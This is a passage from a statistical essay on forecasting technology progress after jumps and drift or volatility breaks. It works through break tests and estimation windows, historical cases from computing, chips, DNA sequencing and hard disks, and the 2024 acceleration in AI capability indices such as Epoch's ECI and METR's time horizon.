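The table gives total log growth since year 20, the last year before the jump. Here g is the gain in the jump year, h is the number of years since then, μ and σ are the old drift and volatility, and μ₂ and σ₂ are the new drift and volatility. The numbers are based on the assumptions that shocks are independent and normal, that a drift break doubles the drift to 0.40, and that a volatility break doubles the volatility to 0.30.

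| Reading | Mean | Standard deviation | Year 26: mean | Year 26: standard deviation | Year 26: growth (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | (h + 1)μ | σ√(h + 1) | 1.20 | 0.37 | 3.3 times (1.6 to 6.8) |
| Tail event | g + hμ | σ√h | 1.80 | 0.34 | 6 times (3.1 to 12) |
| Drift break | g + hμ₂ | σ√h | 2.80 | 0.34 | 16 times (8.5 to 32) |
| Volatility break | g + hμ | σ₂√h | 1.80 | 0.67 | 6 times (1.6 to 23) |

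A measurement error leaves slightly more uncertainty than a tail event, because the true level in year 21 is also unknown.

The chance of at least one more gain of 0.80 or above in the next five years is about 11% after a volatility break. It is about 2% after a drift break, even though total growth is much higher. After a tail event, it is about 1.5% with the heavy-tailed noise used earlier and close to zero with normal noise.

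The drift-break forecast has a misleadingly narrow range because nobody knows the new drift in year 21. If the estimated drift of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.10, the standard deviation for year 26 rises from 0.34 to 0.60. The tail-event forecast assumes that shocks are independent. If they instead carry over from one year to the next at Farmer and Lafond's higher estimate, the carry-over adds 0.38 in year 22, and the central forecast rises from 6 times to about 9 times.

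A common shortcut is to recalculate the drift with the jump included. The average of the 21 gains is 0.23, which puts year 26 at 0.80 + 5 × 0.23 = 1.94, or 7 times the level of year 20. This forecast is about twice the forecast for a measurement error, 15% above the forecast for a tail event and less than half the forecast for a drift break. Recalculating the volatility the same way gives 0.20, which is too high for a tail event and too low for a volatility break.

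### How soon later gains separate the readings

The gain in year 22 usually shows whether the year 21 jump was a measurement error. The expected gain is −0.40 if it was an error and 0.20 if the jump was real, and a forecaster who picks the more likely of the two will be right about 95% of the time. Repeating the year 21 measurement is faster, and it's the better check for a frontier series, which can't fall and so can't show the −0.40 drop.

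The other readings take longer to tell apart. The table shows the average number of gains after the jump needed for the evidence to favour the true reading over another by 20 to 1. It assumes that the two readings start out equally likely and that the forecaster knows what the new drift or volatility would be.

| True reading | Alternative | Gains needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tail event | Drift break | 4 |
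| Drift break | Tail event | 4 |
| Volatility break | Tail event | 4 |
| Tail event | Volatility break | 10 |
| Volatility break | Drift break | 2 |
| Drift break | Volatility break | 6 |

A volatility break takes a long time to rule out because calm years can also occur when volatility is high. The strongest evidence a single year can give for the old volatility is a gain of exactly 0.20, which is only twice as likely under the old volatility as under the doubled one. But a gain of −0.40 is about 200 times as likely under the doubled volatility as under the old one.

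These are best cases, because in practice the forecaster must also estimate the size of the change and the noise may be heavy-tailed.

### Averaging over the readings

Until the evidence is in, a forecaster can weight each forecast by the probability of its reading, using probabilities from a regime-switching filter or from judgement. Suppose these are 10% for a measurement error, 40% for a tail event, 30% for a drift break and 20% for a volatility break. The average forecast for year 26 is

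0.10 × 1.20 + 0.40 × 1.80 + 0.30 × 2.80 + 0.20 × 1.80 = 2.04

or 7.7 times the level of year 20. The standard deviation is 0.68, and about 60% of the variance comes from disagreement between the readings rather than from future shocks.

The average minimises the expected squared error, but it describes the possible outcomes poorly. The combined distribution has one peak near sixfold growth and another near 16-fold, with a dip around 11-fold. Anyone planning for a tenfold improvement needs the chance of reaching it more than the average. The chance of growing at least tenfold is 35%, compared with 7% if the jump was certainly a tail event and 93% if it was certainly a drift break.

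A forecast that combines the two readings has two peaks only after their predictions have had time to diverge. An equal mix of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks if their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart. For a tail event and a drift break, the means are 0.20h apart after h years and the standard deviation is 0.15√h, so the second peak appears in the third year after the jump. Uncertainty about the new drift can remove the second peak. With equal odds and a standard error of 0.10 for the new drift, the distribution for year 26 has a single peak and a long shoulder of higher outcomes.

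### How much of the old record to keep

A forecaster who accepts that the drift has changed might discard every gain from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this need not give the best forecast. Old gains bias the estimate towards the old drift, but they also average out noise. With n old gains, m new ones and a change in drift of δ, the expected squared error of the estimated drift is

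(δ × n/(n + m))² + σ²/(n + m)

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Suppose the drift rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and three gains have arrived since the jump year, which the forecaster leaves out. The best window then contains those three gains and the last two old ones. If the drift has doubled to 0.40, the best window contains only the new gains. If it has risen to just 0.25, the forecaster should keep all 20 old gains.

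Forecasting from the whole record and forecasting from only the new gains do equally well when δ = σ√(1/n + 1/m). This is the denominator of the t-statistic for a break with a fixed date, so discarding the old record improves the forecast only if the expected t is above 1. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error*, derive the same threshold for a wide class of models and find that it rises to as much as 3 if the date is unknown. They therefore test whether a break is large enough to matter for forecasting, rather than whether there is any break at all. In a large collection of macroeconomic and financial series, their test found a third to a half as many breaks as the standard sup-F type of test. Acting on only those breaks gave clearly better forecasts than acting on all the breaks the standard test found.

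Pesaran and Timmermann also compared practical methods on simulated data, with 5,000 simulations for each setup. The series had 100 or 200 observations, and the break came a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. Most of the breaks changed how strongly a variable depended on its own past or on another variable, so they were not drift breaks, but the same trade-off applies. These are the results for 100 observations with a late break, as changes in squared forecast error relative to using all the data:

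| What changed | Estimate the break date, use only later data | Average over many windows, no date estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.7% | +3.0% |
| Effect of the other variable doubled | −60% | −44% |
| Effect of the other variable rose by half | −14% | −21% |
| Only the volatility, which quadrupled | +21% | +4% |

Reacting to a break that never happened did little harm to forecast accuracy here, partly because the dating method rarely found breaks in stable data. Mistaking a change in volatility for a change in the average made forecasts much less accurate. If only the volatility has risen, Pesaran and Timmermann recommend estimating the average from the whole record and using the later data only to set the width of the forecast range.

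*Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) tests a way to forecast random walks whose drift changes. The forecaster estimates the drift from the last few gains, then from longer and longer stretches of the record, and averages the estimates equally. With 100 observations and no break, averaging raised the squared error by about 1% of the noise variance. If the drift had recently changed by 1 standard deviation, averaging lowered the squared error by 19% to 40% of that variance. It also beat estimating the break date with Bai and Perron's method, except when the break was as large as 1 standard deviation. On weekly returns from 20 stock-index futures, typical errors were about 3% smaller than with estimated break dates, but only 0.2% smaller than with all past data.

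A technology with 23 usable gains offers much less scope for this. The next table shows the typical error in each method's drift estimate for the running example, three years after the jump and with year 21 left out.

| Gains used | Drift still 0.20 | Drift now 0.30 | Drift now 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Average over windows of 3 to 23 gains | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Last three | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
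| Last one | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Averaging over windows is an easy way to hedge against a moderate break, but it adapts too slowly if the drift doubles. Its estimate would then average 0.26, still much closer to the old drift than to the new one.

The best window of past data also changes as time passes after a break. In *Forecasting GDP in the presence of breaks*, Kapetanios, Price and Stone (2015) estimated from the data how heavily to discount the past. Soon after the 2008 financial crash, the best forecasts ignored almost everything more than three years old, but by 2015 a longer record was useful again.

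### Forecasts that adapt quickly

Michael Clements, David Hendry and Jennifer Castle have developed forecasting methods that adjust to a break without first identifying it. Much of their work concerns location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average of a series. A drift break is a location shift in the yearly gains.

One of their methods, intercept correction, adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In the running example, the forecast for year 21 was 0.60 too low, so the corrected forecast for year 22 is a gain of 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80. If the drift really had risen to 0.80, the correction would remove the bias immediately. If the jump was a tail event and the drift is still 0.20, the corrected forecast is far too high. Five more gains of 0.80 would put year 26 at about 120 times the level of year 20, compared with about 6 times if the later gains are 0.20.

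Castle, Clements and Hendry point out in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (2016) that the correction even has the wrong sign after a measurement error.

They tested several methods on two UK series. For economic output, they fitted models to data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast annual growth one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011, a period that included a deep recession. Intercept correction, which carries the last error forward, reduced the typical error of a simple model based on past growth from 1.65 to 0.98 percentage points. Annual growth rates in successive quarters overlap, which favours this method, but it also cut the error by 31% for quarterly growth.

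The second series was unemployment from 2009 to 2014, which showed no evident shift relative to what the models expected. The same correction raised the best model's typical error from 0.79 to 1.13 percentage points, an increase of 43%. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only six yearly forecasts, but we would expect treating ordinary noise as a lasting change to add error. Castle and colleagues compare these methods to insurance, because they make forecasts less accurate when there is no break and help only after one.

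A forecaster can average several recent gains instead of using only the latest one. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, show that a four-period average gives much narrower forecast ranges but takes longer to adjust. In the running example, the four-year average rises to 0.35 in year 21. If every later gain is 0.20, it stays at 0.35 until year 25, when the jump leaves the window. The forecaster therefore needs to exclude the jump year from the average, as the tests for a drift break do.

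Another option is to average the cautious and the fast-adapting forecasts. Castle and Hendry report that such averages often came close to the lowest error in simulations, but the pooled forecast was never among the two best in the UK output test. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes a way to set the weights from each forecast's past errors, so that a correction that increases errors gradually loses influence. With one observation a year, the weights would adjust slowly.

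### Keeping the jump in the forecast range

Leaving out the jump year gives a better estimate of the drift, but it can make the forecast range too narrow. Economists faced this problem after the extreme data of early 2020. *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022) found that dropping the pandemic observations may be acceptable for estimating a model's parameters, but not for forecasting, because it can understate uncertainty.

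Keeping the extreme observations in a standard model of changing volatility has the opposite drawback, because such models treat every rise in volatility as long-lasting. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2024) allows for both brief spikes and lasting changes. Its forecast ranges were much less sensitive to outliers, and its model fitted the pandemic period better than the alternatives. For a technology, this means estimating the drift without the jump year but allowing for another jump in the forecast range, through either a heavy-tailed shock or a volatile state.

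Immediately after a jump, there are no later gains in the series from which to estimate any of this. The software package *postshock* (2026) instead adjusts the forecast using what happened in other series after comparable shocks. The quality of the adjustment depends on how closely those shocks match the new one, so a forecaster who borrows from technologies with drift breaks will predict lasting acceleration even if the new jump is a tail event.

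## Breaks and jumps in the history of technology

The drift and volatility are given in the running example, but with real records the analyst has to estimate both, often from data whose definition changed at about the same time as the technology.

### Computing since 1850

Computing has one of the best-documented drift breaks. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus to the PCs of 2006, measuring speed relative to a person calculating by hand. A Chow test put the most likely break in 1944, although neighbouring years fitted almost as well. Nordhaus then fitted a trend to the logarithm of inflation-adjusted cost, letting the slope change every ten years from 1945.

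| Period | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.01 |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 |

The accelerations of 1945 and 1985 both have t-statistics above 6 in absolute value, but this regression uses levels, where a random walk can produce a large t-statistic without a break. The average gains are a safer guide. They rose from about 0.01 before 1945 to 0.47 after it. That difference is significant unless volatility was above about 0.96, even using the stricter threshold of 2.95 that applies when the break date is chosen by searching the data. DNA sequencing, an extremely erratic technology, has a volatility of 0.83 in Farmer and Lafond's data, so the break of the 1940s is secure.

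The 1985 break is less certain. The average gain was 0.36 in the 40 years before it and 0.67 afterwards, but the difference would not be significant if volatility were above 0.39.

Both breaks also coincide with changes in how Nordhaus measured performance. The early figures are based on how long it took to add numbers, and broader measures take over around 1944. That switch can't explain the first break, because addition speed and the combined measure grew at nearly the same rate from 1900 to 1978. Standard benchmark programs enter the data in 1984, after that comparison ends, so it can't rule out their effect on the second break. But processor cycles per second also rose faster, from a gain of 0.04 a year between the 1970s and 1980s to 0.30 a year between the 1980s and 1990s. At least part of the second acceleration was therefore real.

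### Semiconductor prices

Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% a year from 1994 to 2001, and 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. In natural logarithms, these are yearly declines of 0.36, 0.99 and 0.51. Standard tests can't reject a random walk for these prices, so a break test should use quarterly changes in the log price.

Bai and Perron's procedure, limited to two breaks, dates the changes to the second quarter of 1994 and the fourth quarter of 2001, both significant at the 5% level. For memory chips (DRAM), whose prices swing with gluts and shortages, it finds a break in late 1995 that is significant at the 5% level and another in late 2001 that is significant only at the 10% level. A yearly index of all chips from 1975 to 2004 has a single break, in 1995, which is also significant only at the 10% level.

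A price can fall faster because the technology improves faster or because sellers accept thinner margins. Shrinking margins account for most of the acceleration in the fall of memory chip prices in the late 1990s. Faster technological progress also contributed. The time manufacturers needed to shrink the smallest features on a chip by 30% dropped from about three years to two at some point in the 1990s.

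The 2001 break in prices did not come with a similar change in the technology. The two-year cycle continued, and Intel's production cost per transistor on its leading chips fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. Prices fell more slowly because margins recovered and scale and product mix changed. The test correctly found a break in prices, but it would have been wrong to interpret that break as a slowdown in chip technology.

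A few years later, the official US Producer Price Index suggested another slowdown, with microprocessor prices falling very slowly after the mid-2000s. According to the World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015), the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed this to the index's method, which follows the price of each chip model over time. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* explains that Intel largely stopped cutting a chip's price during its life after 2006. The index therefore missed the improvement that came with each new model. An index based on measured performance kept falling rapidly.

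When Coyle and Hampton (2023) include new chip types and cloud computing in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, they find a still later slowdown, with the cost of computation falling more slowly only from the mid-2010s. The date of the slowdown therefore depends on whether the series measures prices, the official index or the cost of a calculation.

### Learning rates in energy technologies

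Studies of energy technologies usually measure progress against production instead of time. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. In *Non-constant learning rates in retrospective experience curve analyses*, Wei, Smith and Sohn (2017) let this rate change partway through the record for six technologies: compact fluorescent lamps, ordinary fluorescent lighting, two kinds of ballast (the part that regulates a fluorescent lamp's current), stationary fuel cells and home solar installations. The learning rate rose in five of the six, and Wei, Smith and Sohn link each change at least partly to government standards or incentives.

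That share depends on the choice of technologies. An earlier laboratory report with the same title, *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, found the bend in five of eight technologies. The journal article left out two of the eight, and neither had a bend. All eight had a known history of government programmes, so the results can't show how often learning rates rise without one.

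Compact fluorescent lamps had the largest published changes in learning rate. *A retrospective analysis of compact fluorescent lamp experience curves* puts the rate at about 21% from 1990 to 1997, and at 51% worldwide and 79% in North America after 1998. If cumulative production had grown at a constant rate, the yearly rate of improvement would have tripled worldwide and risen more than sixfold in North America.

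The North American figure is doubtful because the break falls where two datasets meet. *Retrospective North American CFL Experience Curve Analysis and Correlation to Deployment Programs* (Smith, Wei and Sohn, 2015) takes sales for 1990 to 1997 from one source and for 2000 to 2007 from another, and interpolates the two years between. If the second source includes fewer lamps, production will appear to grow more slowly and each doubling to bring a larger price cut. The worldwide change is better supported, since one source covers the whole period and closely matches the others.

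### DNA sequencing before and after 2008

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) publishes sequencing costs for the centres it funds. Up to October 2007, the figures are for Sanger sequencing, the method used in the Human Genome Project. From January 2008, they are for second-generation machines, which produce far more data but in shorter fragments.

The cost of reading a million DNA letters fell by a factor of 104 in the year to October 2008, a gain of 4.65. The newer machines read shorter fragments, which are harder to assemble, so NHGRI assumes that they must read each part of a genome 30 times instead of six. Its cost per genome includes this correction, which cuts the gain to 3.04. The table uses October figures, except in 2001 and 2002, where it uses September figures.

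| Year | Cost per genome | Gain since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million | |
| 2002 | $61 million | 0.44 |
| 2003 | $40 million | 0.43 |
| 2004 | $19 million | 0.77 |
| 2005 | $14 million | 0.29 |
| 2006 | $10 million | 0.28 |
| 2007 | $7.1 million | 0.38 |
| 2008 | $343,000 | 3.04 |
| 2009 | $70,000 | 1.58 |
| 2010 | $29,000 | 0.88 |
| 2011 | $7,700 | 1.32 |
| 2012 | $6,600 | 0.16 |
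| 2013 | $5,100 | 0.26 |
| 2014 | $5,700 | −0.12 |
| 2015 | $1,200 | 1.53 |

The six gains before the switch average 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The 2008 gain is 14 standard deviations above that average. If shocks are normally distributed, a gain at least this large has a probability of about 1 in 50,000, after allowing for the uncertainty of estimating the average and standard deviation from only six gains. Random variation like that in the earlier gains is therefore not a credible explanation.

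The jump is sharp partly because of how the costs were counted. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the centres still used some Sanger machines after 2008, but the published curve switched completely to the newer ones. The curve also leaves out the cost of testing a new platform before routine use. A series that averaged over all machines in use would have fallen more gradually.

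By October 2009 an analyst had one yearly gain after the jump year, 1.58. With a dummy variable for 2008, this gain gives a t-statistic of 5.9 for a higher drift, above the threshold of 2.6. The quarterly data also support a higher drift, since the gain in each of the six quarters after April 2008 was larger than in any quarter before the switch.

But if shocks carry over at Farmer and Lafond's higher rate, the 2008 shock alone would have raised the expected gain for 2009 to about 2.1, more than the actual gain. The analyst could conclude that fast progress had continued for a second year, but not that it would last. The 2010 gain was the first without carry-over, but its t-statistic of 2.3 was below the threshold. Adding the 2011 gain raised the t-statistic to almost 4, so the evidence for a faster drift became strong just as the fast period ended.

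In October 2009, extrapolating the latest gain of 1.58 a year would have produced a forecast of $26 per genome by October 2014, while assuming a return to the old drift would have produced one of $8,100. The actual cost was $5,700.

From 2016 on, the cost per million letters gives a comparable yearly gain, because the assumed number of readings stays at 30. The average yearly gain was 0.14 from October 2015 to November 2021. Over the 12 years after October 2009 it was 0.40, almost the same as before the switch, so no lasting drift break began in 2008. A single tail event doesn't fit either, because the 2011 gain was almost 5 standard deviations above the old drift and came too late to be carry-over. The best description is a fast four-year period in which the cost fell by a factor of about 920.

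Progress has also been more erratic since then. The yearly gains after October 2009 have a standard deviation of 0.58, about three times the earlier figure, which suggests a break in volatility as well. Farmer and Lafond's single drift of 0.84 for DNA sequencing is about twice the average before the switch and half the average during the fast period.

### Hard disks after their fast period

The storage density of hard disks, the amount of data per square inch, roughly doubled each year from the late 1990s to about 2002, a yearly gain of about 0.7 in natural log. It grew by around 40% a year, a gain of 0.34, for the rest of that decade, and by only 10% to 15% a year in the 2010s. A forecast that extrapolated the fast period would have been too high.

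A forecast made in 2002 by extending the yearly doubling of the fastest years would have had density rising 32-fold in five years, while growth of 40% a year gives about a fivefold rise. Progress was still rapid by the standards of most technologies, but it was a large downward break for anyone who had planned around yearly doubling. The later pace looks unusually slow if it is compared only with the years around 2000, but over a longer record the boom looks like the unusual period.

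### Progress in steps

All these readings assume that a technology normally improves a little each year. In 2012 Ashish Sood, Gareth James, Gerard Tellis and Ji Zhu proposed a different model, called Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat, jumps, and then stays flat again. The length of the wait and the size of the step depend on conditions such as the number of competitors and the number of previous steps.

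The Step And Wait model, fitted to 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets, predicted better than eight other models, including Moore's law, its equivalent for disk storage (Kryder's law) and S-shaped growth curves. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law held across markets, or even for every technology within one market. More competitors meant smaller steps and longer waits, and technologies with long average waits continued to improve in large steps.

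If a technology normally advances in steps, a jump is part of that pattern rather than noise around a steady drift or a break. Suppose a technology has a 25% chance each year of a step of 0.80 and otherwise doesn't improve. Its drift is 0.20, as in the running example, but its volatility is 0.35. A gain of 0.80 is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about five such gains should occur in 20 years. If each year's chance is independent, the expected gain after a step is still 0.20, so the central forecast is the same as after a tail event. If the next step takes time to prepare, the forecast for the next year or two should be lower.

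Steps also undermine a standard precaution, which is to add a dummy variable for every jump year. Doing so would leave this technology with an estimated drift of zero, because the jumps are its only progress. The dummy also affects the result for DNA sequencing, where the average gain from 2011 to 2021 is 0.27 with the 2015 jump and 0.13 without it. Only the lower figure is significantly below the average from before 2008, so there is a significant fall in drift only if a dummy removes the 2015 jump.

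Real changes in pace also become harder to detect. If steps became twice as frequent after 20 years, the drift would double to 0.40, but the expected t-statistic would take 30 years or more to pass the ordinary threshold, compared with about three years in the running example.

The running example fits this model poorly. Its first 20 gains cluster around 0.20, whereas about 15 of them would be zero for a technology with these steps. An analyst can therefore check for flat years before the jump, although in a frontier series these may only mean that nobody set a record.

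The step model's success is compatible with the good forecasts from smooth trends. Nagy and colleagues compared six smooth laws on the costs of 62 technologies but didn't test a step model. Wright's law, which assumes a constant learning rate, did best, and Moore's law, which assumes a constant drift, was close behind. Many of their series also describe whole industries, where one producer's step can coincide with another's flat period, so the average looks smooth. Steps are more likely to be visible in the performance of a single technology.

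### What a known cause adds

A known change of method, such as NHGRI's switch in January 2008, can justify using the lower threshold for testing a break at a fixed date. The switch explains the sudden drop in sequencing costs, but not how long fast progress would last. Costs kept falling quickly for years after that switch to new equipment. In 2015 another new system, the Illumina HiSeq X Ten, brought a second large drop, mainly by running many instruments in parallel with largely unchanged chemistry, but costs then stopped falling for several years.

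Many important inventions do not visibly change the slope of the trend. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum tubes appear in 1942, transistors in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971, but only vacuum tubes coincide with a clear acceleration. The trend hardly changed after 1955 or 1965, and it slowed after 1975. One could still credit the microprocessor with the 1985 acceleration, 14 years after it appeared, but an explanation that allows such long delays can fit almost any date. Similarly, hard disk makers introduced perpendicular recording in 2005, which stands the magnetic bits on end to fit more of them, but density did not return to doubling every year.

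The date of a cause may also be uncertain, which lets an analyst choose the date that fits the break. The semiconductor industry's technology roadmap first dated the shift to two-year cycles to the mid-1990s, which matched the break in prices. Its 2005 edition moved the shift to 1998, about three years after prices had begun to fall faster. Records of when manufacturers introduced new processes point to 1993.

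It is easy to find a cause after the fact when there are many candidates. For compact fluorescent lamps, Smith and colleagues consider new policies, better ballasts, trade tariffs and electricity prices. Suppose five notable events fall at random in an 18-year record, and the analyst accepts any event within a year of the break as its cause. A break at a random date would then have roughly a 60% chance of matching at least one event. A fairer test is to list all major changes of method, including those with no faster drift afterward, and count how many preceded a faster drift.

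A proposed cause is more convincing if it also predicts a change in another measurement. Faster chip technology should shorten the time between manufacturing generations, and in the 1990s it did. A slowdown in 2001 should have lengthened that time or slowed the fall in Intel's production cost per transistor, and neither happened.

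## The change of slope in AI capability measures in 2024

Two measures of AI capability began to rise faster in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Analysts usually plot both as frontier series, which show the best result to date. Both records are short, so a few large steps can look much like a drift break.

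### Two ways to measure capability

A single benchmark, or fixed set of test problems, covers only a short stretch of progress, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the ECI, combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale. As Epoch AI explains, the method gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and assumes that results follow an S-curve as capability overtakes difficulty. Analysts can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Analysts measure ECI trends as differences in points, without taking logarithms.

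A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. Because horizons grow exponentially, analysts usually report their doubling time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, its natural logarithm rises by 1.2 a year.

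### Epoch's bent line

Epoch AI looked for a change of slope in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a record, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
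| Speed-up | 1.9 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The bent line had a lower (better) BIC than a straight line, 47.0 against 50.4. Its AIC was also lower, by 5.2 points, but only by 2.7 after the correction for short records. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

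The comparisons and the resampling both treat each record as an independent draw around a line, so they are likely to find a false break if the series is a random walk. Epoch's AIC scores imply a t-statistic of about 3.2 for the change in slope. The 5% threshold for a random walk with 17 evenly spaced observations would be roughly 7, an estimate scaled down from the threshold of 9 for 30 observations.

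### The same records as a random walk

Epoch published its scores, so it's possible to run the test on gains instead. Taking the best ECI score at the end of each quarter gives 16 quarterly gains from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. The gains average 7.8 points a year up to March 2024 and 15.7 points a year afterwards, close to Epoch's two slopes. But the t-statistic for the difference is only 1.2, and no other break date in the middle of the record gives a higher one. If the break and its date count as two extra parameters, as in Epoch's comparison, BIC now favours a constant drift by about 4 points.

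The result is weak because the early record consists mostly of two steps. The frontier rose by 9.6 points in the first quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5, and by 7.2 points in the first quarter of 2023, when it released GPT-4. The frontier didn't move in six of the other seven quarters before April 2024. A random walk that produces steps like these could also produce two fast years without a change in drift.

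A newer set of ECI scores, which Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, extends the record. The newer set leaves out models from before 2023, but GPT-4's scores in the two sets differ by no more than 0.4 points, so the older scores can be used for the early quarters. The next table compares gains before and after the end of March 2024, using data to June 2026 and three starting dates.

| Record starts | Average gain before (points a year) | Average gain after (points a year) | t |
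|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| March 2022, just after GPT-3.5 | 3.9 | 16.0 | 2.9 |
| March 2023, just after GPT-4 | 0.3 | 16.0 | 4.8 |

The test result depends on the starting date. With the earliest start, t is below even the fixed-date threshold of about 2.1, while with the latest it is well above the search threshold of 2.95. A record that starts just after a big step leaves out the step but includes the lull that followed, so the estimate of the old drift is too low. With the earliest start, much of the first step could be measurement error, because few benchmarks cover the models of 2021 and early 2022, and the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122 points.

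These t-statistics are rough because the quarterly gains of a frontier series aren't normally distributed or independent, but they still show how much of the statistical confidence in the 2024 break came from assuming that records scatter independently around a line.

### Eight curves and no random walk

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a harder test, comparing curves by how well they would have predicted later results rather than how well they fit past data. The report covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

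Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one could bend at a single date, five steepened smoothly in different ways, and one used separate lines for reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, and for other models. Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

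Three of the four measures had accelerated, and separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted them best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep, though several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well. A single straight line worked best for the fourth measure, WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect most breaks.

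None of the eight curves was a random walk with drift. That matters because, in such a walk, a fitted line can lie well below the latest score after a large step and forecast badly even if the drift hasn't changed.

A small version of Epoch's test shows the size of this effect. At the end of each quarter from June 2024 to December 2025, it uses only the scores known by then to forecast the best ECI score six months later.

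| Forecasting rule | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Straight line through quarterly scores since March 2022 | 7.6 |
| Random walk, one drift since March 2022 | 4.7 |
| Random walk, one drift since December 2021 | 3.7 |
| Random walk, drift estimated only from gains after March 2024 | 3.5 |

A random walk with constant drift avoids most of the straight line's disadvantage. Given a long enough record, it does almost as well as one that restarts in March 2024, a date that nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have known to pick. Some of the acceleration that Epoch found relative to a straight line therefore comes from large, lasting steps in the frontier.

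The later forecasts are better evidence for a drift break. All seven forecasts that assumed a constant drift since March 2022 were too low, and the last three missed by 2.6 to 4.1 points. Forecasts using the drift estimated after March 2024 missed by less than one point each time. There are only seven forecasts and they overlap, but repeated underestimates are what we would expect if the drift had risen and the forecasts had not accounted for it.

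### A jump and a steeper slope

In Epoch's newer data, the trend line for frontier reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, the new line was about 4.7 points above the old one, a gap equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. On this reading, the arrival of reasoning models combined a level shift with a drift break.

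A jump in September 2024 also explains why the bend in Epoch's line came too early for the usual explanation, the arrival of reasoning models. The 90% interval for the bend ended on 19 August 2024, before any reasoning model was available. Epoch required its two segments to meet, so the line couldn't jump and had to steepen earlier. The separate lines for reasoning and other models cross in early February 2024, and a jump in September would produce a bend somewhere between those two months.

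The steeper slope doesn't depend on the jump. The ECI frontier rose 13 points a year in the six quarters after December 2024, when OpenAI released the full o1 model.

It is less clear whether reasoning models caused the steeper slope. Among models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning, the best score rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024. Over the following year it rose by 11.1 points, from 126.5 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to 137.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year does not show this acceleration. It began before the first reasoning model and brought non-reasoning models most of the way to the new pace. Epoch notes that several changes came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks) and more computing power used for each answer.

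Epoch also chose its categories after seeing the results, much as Perron chose 1929. Reasoning models are a plausible cause of the faster rise in scores since 2024, but Epoch already knew about that rise when it chose to draw separate lines for them.

### How quickly a doubling would show

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses synthetic data to test how soon its method would detect an acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the method reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. This seems surprisingly fast compared with the delays of three to seven years calculated earlier for yearly data.

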